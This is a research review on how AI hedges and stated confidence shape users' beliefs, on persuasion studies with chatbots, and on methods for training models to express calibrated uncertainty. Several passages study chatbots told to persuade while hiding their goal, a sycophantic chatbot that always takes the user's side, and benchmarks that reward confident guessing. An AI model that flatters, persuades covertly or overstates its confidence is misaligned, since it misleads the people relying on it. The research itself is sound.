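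Llama's response to climate sceptics avoids false balance, but it may not persuade them. Aklin and Urpelainen's result suggests that insisting more on the consensus could push sceptics who also distrust scientists further away from it. Cheon studied the models' answers but did not test how they affect sceptics' beliefs.

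## AI answers on opinions and political issues

Answers about whether a policy is fair can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so experiments on opinions measure how much beliefs shift instead of accuracy. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured belief shift for both factual claims and opinions in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, and varied how confident the AI sounded.

### One answer in six versions

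Each of the 304 participants in the United States judged 12 factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and 12 controversial opinions taken from Reddit. They set a slider between 0 and 100 to show how likely a claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion. The slider couldn't rest on 50, so everyone had to take a side. They then read an AI's answer, said which side they thought it took, and set the slider again.

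A language model wrote each answer in six versions. Low-detail versions gave one source and one fact, while high-detail versions gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. At each level of detail, one version had hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", and another had emphatic words such as "undoubtedly".

The researchers call the remaining version "medium confidence", but it was a plain statement with neither hedges nor strengtheners, which is what the model wrote by default. The experiment had no mildly hedged version, so the paper's advice that a "moderately confident tone" persuades best doesn't mean that "probably" persuades better than a flat assertion.

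The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this. On opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

### Belief switch and belief shift

Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each slider position, so beliefs run from −50 to +50 and the sign shows which side a person is on. They then compute two measures:

- A belief switch occurs when the sign changes.
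- Belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before), where a is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it.

Suppose someone starts at −20, reads an AI's argument for the claim and ends at +10. She has switched sides, and her belief shift is 30. Someone who moves from +10 to +40 after reading the same argument has the same shift but hasn't switched sides. A study that recorded only final decisions would miss the second person's change.

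After reading the AI's answer, people moved from the opposite side to the AI's side in 21% of all trials. The share who agreed with the AI rose by only about 16 percentage points, so people must have moved away from its side in about 5% of trials.

### Plain answers moved people furthest

The table combines both tasks and both levels of detail.

| Wording | Mean belief shift | How much people felt the AI influenced them (0–100) | Trials with a move against the AI |
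|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% |

Plain and emphatic answers both shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones. Only plain answers significantly raised the odds of switching sides compared with hedged answers, roughly doubling them. The paper doesn't test plain answers directly against emphatic ones. Judging by its standard errors, the 2.4-point gap between them in belief shift is probably real, but the evidence isn't strong. The result is consistent with the trivia game in which people relied on plain statements about as often as on those with strengtheners.

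Detail mattered about as much as tone. Adding detail to a hedged answer multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4, while removing the hedge from a low-detail answer multiplied them by about 2.1. The paper gives the mean shift as 11.6 for both levels of detail, which must be a mistake, since it also reports a significant difference between them. The overall mean was about 13.1 and each level had half the trials, so if 11.6 is right for low detail, the high-detail mean should be about 14.7.

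People also moved further on factual claims than on opinions (15.4 against 10.9). Agreement with the AI rose by similar amounts, from 63% to 80% on facts and from 50% to 65% on opinions, but fewer people disagreed with the AI about facts to begin with. The net gain was therefore equal to about 45% of those who didn't already agree on facts, compared with 30% on opinions. Participants also earned a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave them a reason to follow good evidence.

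The paper doesn't show whether tone works the same way on opinions. Its statistical model includes the task and the wording, but assumes that wording has the same effect in every task. An emphatic answer could easily be less persuasive on opinions, where nobody can have the certainty that "undoubtedly" implies, and the pooled figures wouldn't show it. The pooling also treats ten points of agreement with an opinion as equal to ten points of probability that a fact is true.

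These participants were well disposed towards AI, with 94% reporting at least moderate trust in it. They read one prepared answer at a time and couldn't ask questions.

### When people move away from the AI

The table's figures for moves against the AI come from the paper's counts: 553 for hedged answers, 429 for plain ones and 425 for emphatic ones, out of 2,432 trials each. The paper's text gives 45.1% for emphatic answers, which would be nearly 1,100 trials rather than 425. According to the text, plain answers also made such moves more likely, which contradicts the counts. The coefficient, standard error and p-value given for this claim are the same as those reported for belief switches, so someone probably copied the passage from one analysis to the other. The 5-point difference between hedged and plain answers looks too large to be chance, but needs a proper test.

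Many of the moves against the AI's position were misunderstandings. People misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of trials, and three-quarters of those trials ended in a move against its actual position, compared with 13% of the rest. But misreading doesn't explain why hedged answers were followed by more of these moves, because people misread hedged and emphatic answers almost equally often (246 and 248 times).

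Some of the extra moves may have been sensible. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the 2016 Olympics were in Rio, and the AI replies that it "might be" Rio. If she expected a confident answer, the hedge is a reason to lower her confidence, even though the AI agrees with her. That drop would count as a move against the AI. The paper doesn't report how many of the moves came from people who initially agreed with the AI.

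### Facts and tone in political conversations

An AI can give far more detail in a conversation than in one prepared answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to persuade with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies tested, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

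*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

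The AI used fewer hedges than the humans, but also fewer strengtheners, and adjusting for both left its advantage intact, so sounding surer didn't explain that advantage. The study doesn't show whether hedges affect political beliefs, since the researchers never varied them.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

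It would be too simple to conclude that more facts always persuade better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a GPT-4 model argue against conspiracy theories that people believed, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. These are some of the results from 1,290 people:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
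| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. Brief conversations had half as many words and a third fewer claims, but were at least as persuasive. Apart from the standard group, each group had only about 130 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that a few relevant facts can produce most of the effect.

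Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found no general advantage for facts. In two experiments with 19,145 people, instructing models to use information made some more persuasive and others less. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on support for a policy from 17 percentage points to 20, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

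Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Each extra point for hedging and acknowledging trade-offs was associated with 0.117 points less attitude change on a five-point scale. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The hedging result agrees with Wu's experiment but is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot may concede trade-offs in response to a user who is already resisting.

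### Why a hedge can't reveal a one-sided speaker

An AI can mislead people about a political issue without making any doubtful claims. The chatbot in the number puzzle misled people this way, by picking true examples that fit their guesses. Suppose researchers have published ten studies of a policy, of which seven are favourable if the policy works and three are if it doesn't. A user who thinks the policy is as likely to work as not asks an assistant about it, and the assistant accurately describes three favourable studies.

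Three studies picked at random would all be favourable 29% of the time if the policy works and 0.8% of the time if it doesn't. If the assistant picked them that way, the user should multiply her odds by 35, which raises her confidence that the policy works from 50% to 97%. But if somebody had told the assistant to argue for the policy, it would have picked three favourable studies whether or not the policy works, so its choice is no evidence and she should stay at 50%.

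If a model's claims about a political issue are all accurate, hedging them wouldn't help a user judge how much to infer from what the model chooses to say. That would take a warning about the model itself, because a hedge only indicates how likely a particular claim is to be true.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a disclosure in late July 2026, days before an EU rule began requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Each of 1,500 UK adults had a short conversation about one of 60 policy issues, chosen from Hackenburg's 2025 study because people had been relatively easy to persuade on them. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and used the fact-based instruction from that study.

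Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

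The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI (at least 98% did in every group). Of those who saw no label, 30% remembered seeing one. A label may have more effect where the source isn't obvious. In the UK experiment *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated an article as less accurate when it was labeled as written by AI.

The disclosure of intent didn't make people leave early. Those who received it wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, and reported arguing back more in their heads. They also found the conversation more manipulative and were more willing to support penalties for the campaign behind it.

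Part of the effect may come from the order to hide the goal, which sounds more sinister than an open attempt to persuade. The experiment tested the order and the goal together, so it can't separate their effects. On the other hand, all three groups knew that the chatbot spoke for "a campaign promoting this policy". People who didn't know this might have reacted more strongly to learning its purpose.

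### General warnings about AI persuasion

Only an honest campaign would publish its chatbot's instructions, but a general warning doesn't need the campaign's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some people before a conversation that language models make honest mistakes, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

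In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle. Some people in the second study also learned which side their chatbot had been instructed to take.

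| Study and warning | Reduction in persuasion (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 topics, general warning | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 topics, general warning and the chatbot's side | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Naming the chatbot's side added almost nothing to the effect of the general warning, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gain. Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. That figure is probably less reliable than it appears. When they pooled the results in points, warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the chatbot's persuasiveness varied a lot between topics.

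The warning mentioned both honest mistakes and hidden motives, and the studies didn't test these separately. The mention of motives probably had more effect, because in Kim's medical experiment, people who saw no hedges accepted most of the wrong answers despite a notice about possible errors.

The warnings didn't significantly lower people's overall trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people kept believing accurate information, which neither Orchinik and Rand nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested.

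A chatbot can also lose users' trust without losing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and see it as less objective. But the banner left them about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

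The paper's title overstates this a little. The researchers had decided in advance to count an effect as negligible only if they could rule out anything above 0.15 standard deviations. The warnings about flattery could still have reduced how right people felt by about 0.2 standard deviations, so that result is inconclusive. It is plausible, though, that people resist a chatbot more readily when it argues against them than when it tells them they behaved well.

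### Warnings can weaken accurate information too

The most direct evidence on accurate information is in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on one of six questions, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the other political side. The strongest version of this message added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party the participant opposed.

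Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely gave up the misconception was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they didn't simply stop listening.

Democrats and Republicans read opposite accounts of the same model, so at least one account was wrong. A political opponent of an AI company could publish the same kind of warning, and it would make the model's true statements less persuasive whether or not the accusation was fair.

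A warning doesn't always have this effect. In the conspiracy experiment, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no significant difference. This may be because the evidence against many conspiracy theories is strong enough to persuade someone who is on guard. The warning also mentioned only an attempt to persuade, not bias or selective evidence. But only 132 people received it, and the data can't quite rule out that it halved the AI's persuasive effect.

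No study here compared how the same warning affects true and false claims from the same chatbot. Hackenburg's finding that people can hardly tell the two apart suggests that a warning will often weaken both. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims, eight of them true, and each would move a listener 10 points. A warning that halved every shift would prevent 10 points of movement towards falsehoods, but also 40 points towards truths. Hedges that halved the effect of only the two false claims would prevent the same 10 points without weakening the true claims.

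However, the chatbot would have to identify which two claims were false and express its doubts. A chatbot whose operator has told it to persuade people may do neither, in which case someone else has to warn them.

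## Training models to say how sure they are

Hedging a chatbot's doubtful claims can protect users with fewer drawbacks than warning them about everything it says. But the usual way of training chatbots seems to make them less likely to hedge.

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then answers many questions, and training adjusts it to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

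### How ratings discourage hedges

Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after RLHF. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 that had only been fine-tuned. After RLHF, the models used more strengtheners than hedges, which suggests that RLHF caused the change.

They then tested an open reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually turn scores into predicted preferences with this formula:

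chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

By that formula, an average hedged answer would lose to an average plain statement 99.7% of the time and to an average answer with a strengthener 94% of the time, so a model trained on such scores would soon stop hedging.

The ratings behind this reward model show a much weaker bias than the model does. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, so a text with a hedge was rejected about 53% of the time. A text with a strengthener was rejected 52% of the time. The reward model's bias may be stronger because two answers about a capital city may differ only in their wording, while the rated texts differed in many other ways. The scores also come from a single reward model, and others may show a weaker bias.

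Raters may also miss errors in text that sounds sure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers for quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

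The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though tone may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound surer. When a separate group rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did, so a model can get a higher rating for a confident wrong answer than for a refusal.

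Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, which is cheaper than paying people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether these judges ignore hedges. The researchers took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, and added a hedge or a strengthener without changing the content. The judges also saw the correct answer to each question. The table shows how often they accepted 844 right answers from GPT-4.

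| Judge | Plain statement | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges marked hedged answers down, GPT-4o by 19 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo scored them slightly higher. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and could reasonably raise doubt about whether the response counts as an answer. Still, nine people who graded 100 of the answers against the same key were right 87.3% of the time when the answers had no hedges and 87.0% when they did.

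The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5, it picked GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased against hedging. But developers who use an AI judge to evaluate a model they trained to hedge should first check whether the judge penalizes hedges.

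The human graders didn't show the bias Hosking found in crowdworkers, probably because they had the correct answers in front of them, while the crowdworkers had to find errors on their own. Tone most influences people who can't easily check the content, which includes most users.

### How tests reward guessing

A scoring rule can encourage overconfidence even when the grader is perfectly fair. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that guessing is always the better strategy under this rule. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't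 know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

The researchers propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the deduction should be t ÷ (1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right then has this expected score:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

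This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher. For a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

The assistant from the earlier example got 45 of its 50 "I'm sure" answers right and 30 of its 50 "I'm not sure" answers. The table shows how it would score if it answered every question, or if it said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure.

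| Deduction for a wrong answer | Threshold | Answers all 100 | Answers only when sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −150 | 0 |

Admitting when it doesn't know, rather than guessing, leaves the assistant 30 points lower if wrong answers carry no deduction, but 30 points higher if each one loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests that developers compete on to adopt such rules, because adding a few tests of honesty won't change much if all the others still reward guessing.

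This argument is about declining to answer. In principle, hedging doesn't affect a right-or-wrong score, since "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" contains the right answer. In practice, the grader is often an AI judge that tends to penalize hedging too.

Right-or-wrong scoring also hides how often a model is wrong when it does give an answer, which matters to users. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 500, the first gives 300 wrong answers and says "I don't know" 200 times, while the second gives 25 wrong answers and says "I don't know" 475 times. Both score 500, but about 38% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the second's.

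But if a model can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong, declining to answer will also withhold some right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and it would withhold less than 5% only with an AUC of 0.95 or more. They report that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In one set of test results they plot, most leading models rarely decline to answer and so make many errors, while the models that decline often also give fewer right answers.

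Their solution is to give the answer with a hedge. If a model has a group of answers that are each 60% likely to be right, withholding them all loses the right ones, and stating them all flatly misleads users about the other 40%. A hedged answer gives users the information and warns them that it may be wrong. The experiments described earlier suggest that this works best for users who can check the answer. Many others will reject a hedged answer, and they lose almost as much as if the model had withheld it.

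### Matching words to the model's confidence

Researchers who train models to hedge have pursued two aims. Speaker calibration means that the model's wording matches how confident it is, and listener calibration means that the reader's resulting belief matches the truth.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the first aim into a score:

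faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − model confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based on its wording alone. To measure the model's confidence, the researchers ask it the same question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict the first one. Suppose a model answers "It's definitely Nouakchott", and six of the 20 further answers name another city. Its confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. If "definitely" has a decisiveness of 0.95, the answer scores 1 − (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.75. "It's probably Nouakchott", which might have a decisiveness of 0.75, would score 1 − (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.95.

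A model that is confident about nearly everything could do well on this score without ever hedging. To prevent that, the researchers sort the answers into ten groups by model confidence and average the scores across the groups. A model that always sounds certain then gets about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random.

Without instructions to hedge, the Gemini and GPT models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they almost never hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty sometimes raised their scores, at best to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions. But the models often hedged when they were confident and sounded certain when they weren't. *MetaFaith* (2025) found similar results with other models, which scored about 0.5 or less by default and gained up to 0.2 when instructed to express uncertainty.

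Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, got larger gains from training. Their method has five steps, followed by ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Sample an answer to a question. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. They skipped this step in practice, since almost all of the answers made only one claim.
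3. Estimate the model's confidence in the claim from the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence. "Possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70, "quite likely" 0.70 to 0.80 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. Anything higher is "certain".
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

The model then trains on its own rewritten answers. The table gives the faithfulness scores for three small open models.

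| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge inside the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The largest of the three models did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. The training took about two and a half hours on one chip. GPT-5 rated how decisive the answers sounded. Its ratings agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 100, so the scores probably reflect real differences in wording, but they don't measure whether users made better decisions.

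Some of the resulting answers read oddly. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo model replied that the director was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This matches the model's confidence, but a user would probably prefer "I don't know".

The method's main advantage is that it needs no answer key, because it compares the model's answers only with each other. Its main weakness is that it therefore can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. Such a mistake gets a measured confidence of 1, and training will teach the model to call it "certain". Yona, Geva and Matias call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. That may be true, but users are least likely to check the mistakes a model states confidently.

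The training examples also go out of date. If developers teach a model to hedge on a fact and it learns that fact in later training, the hedge no longer matches the model's confidence. So developers have to train hedging late or repeat that training.

### Whether models' hedges track their confidence

These scores are calculated as if a model's hedges meant what people take them to mean. Hedges could still be informative if a model used them differently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident and "probably" whenever it was 60% confident, a user could in principle learn what each word meant.

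Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They again measured each model's confidence by resampling its answers, then averaged it across the sentences that contained each hedge. They treated the absence of a hedge as another expression of confidence.

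The expressions' average confidence levels were close together. Their standard deviation was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean for GPT-5 were 85%, most of its expressions would stand for a confidence between 71% and 99%. The models' confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0% to 100%, so the narrow range isn't because they were always confident.

Most models ranked their expressions consistently across different sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, although one small Qwen model showed no drop. A user can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but often not much from which hedge they choose.

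The meanings of hedges also shifted between subjects. Liu and Cohan used the model's average confidence for each hedge on one set of questions to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set. Someone who has learned how confident a model is when it says "probably" about geography may therefore misjudge its confidence when it says "probably" about medicine.

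None of these models had been trained with a method like Eikema's, so the results show what happens without it. They still suggest that developers should teach models a few phrases for clearly different levels of confidence, rather than rely on a large vocabulary to convey fine distinctions.

### Matching the reader's belief to the truth

In listener calibration, a text is well calibrated if its readers can make well-calibrated predictions about related questions (Band, Li and colleagues, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024). This definition also suits long answers, which contain many claims and have no single probability of being right.

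Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote several versions of a passage on the same topic, and another model merged them, stating claims more confidently if they appeared in more versions. Llama 2 was then trained to write passages like the merged ones. In the second stage, it wrote a passage, and a simulated reader used the passage to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. Llama 2 got a higher reward the more probability the reader assigned to the right answer. In evaluations with both people and models, the resulting text was better calibrated than text from models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy.

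Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a simpler kind of listener in *LACIE*. For each trivia question, the model being trained produces several answers. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the correct answer and decides from the wording whether to accept each of the model's answers. The researchers then check the answers against a key. Training favours answers that the listener judged correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, over those it misjudged. The model can only do well by sounding sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

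When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones as before. This is a much better result than that of the random hedges in the medical experiment, which also left people with fewer right answers. It is some of the best evidence that training a model can improve people's judgement, though the experiment tested only trivia.

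Other methods train the stated confidence directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as the tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer, and subtract a penalty for being far from the truth:

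reward = outcome − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports a confidence of 0.60, its expected reward is 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36. If it reports 0.95, the expected reward falls to 0.24. For any probability p, reporting p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p².

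The first term of the reward gives the model a reason to answer correctly. With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by answering every question with nonsense and reporting a confidence of zero. Because honest reporting earns p², the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The researchers found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on, while the ordinary reward made calibration worse. The model learns to report numbers, so a developer who wants hedges still has to translate the numbers into words.

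*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. The system estimates the model's confidence, for example from how many of 20 sampled answers agree, and corrects the estimate using a formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted on questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and another model works them into the answer. If a model's answers agree 90% of the time but are right only 60% of the time, the system can learn to write "likely" instead of "certain". This addresses the weakness in Eikema's method, at least on average.

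When confidence was estimated from agreement, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions, and by 30% to 62% when Yeh and colleagues fitted the formula on one set and used it on another. However, three small language models took the place of human readers, so the figures measure how models would interpret the hedges. The correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original estimate did, because it adjusts all answers with the same confidence by the same amount.

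### When the two aims conflict

A model that accurately reports its confidence can still mislead readers if that confidence is too high. In the puzzle study, wording that matched GPT-4.1's probabilities would have sounded almost certain nearly every time, even though the model got almost half of its moves wrong.

The aims can also conflict when the model's confidence is accurate, because readers may misjudge what it means. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who got advice from an AI along with its confidence. They used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to such advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's final judgements. The best adjustment made the AI look more confident than it was, and it improved those judgements in tasks that used images, text and tables.

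Suppose a user moves only halfway from 50% towards whatever confidence the AI reports. If the AI honestly reports 70%, she ends up at 60%. If it reports 90%, she ends up at 70%, which is the right belief. The AI can therefore achieve listener calibration here only by overstating its confidence, which violates speaker calibration.

There are practical reasons to prefer honesty here. A second user who takes the AI at its word will believe 90%. People who get feedback also learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence, as they did within fifty rounds in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and the first user would then need an even bigger exaggeration to reach the right belief. Vodrahalli's participants also tended to trust the AI too little, whereas many of the experiments with chatbots found that people trusted it too much. For those users, the same method would mean expressing more doubt than the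 model has.

Other adjustments for the reader seem harmless. Bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a model needs a stronger expression of doubt in Japanese to convey the same uncertainty. This is a matter of translation, since the phrases mean different things in the two languages. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a similar compromise, a rule that matched wording to the model's confidence using thresholds chosen from readers' reactions. A reasonable policy would adapt the wording to how readers understand it, but keep the probability it expresses the same for everyone.

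### Questions without an answer key

Every method that trains a model's confidence to match the truth requires a way to tell which answers are correct during training. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* depends on whether the answer was correct, LACIE depends on which answers the listener should have accepted, and Yeh's correction uses questions with known answers. Kalai's deductions require someone to be able to mark an answer wrong. None of these methods can be applied to a question such as whether a wealth tax is fair, because it has no outcome to score against.

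Speaker calibration can still produce a number in such cases, but it may mean little. Suppose a model answers the question about the wealth tax 20 times. If developers have trained it to describe both sides every time, none of its answers contradict each other, and its measured confidence is 1. If they have trained it to say yes every time, its confidence is also 1, and under Eikema's table it would call the tax "certain" to be fair. In both cases the measure reflects a habit the model learned in training. A model that says yes 11 times and no nine times would call it "possible" that the tax is fair, which makes a disagreement about values sound like a gap in the model's knowledge.

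The researchers mostly avoid this problem. Yona, Aharoni and Geva excluded ambiguous questions, and Yona, Geva and Matias set contested claims aside. But the later paper argues that a single confidence score isn't enough, because a model can be unsure for different reasons. It may not remember a fact, the question may be unclear, or it may be unclear how the model should behave. Each reason calls for a different hedge, and training a model to identify the reason remains unsolved.

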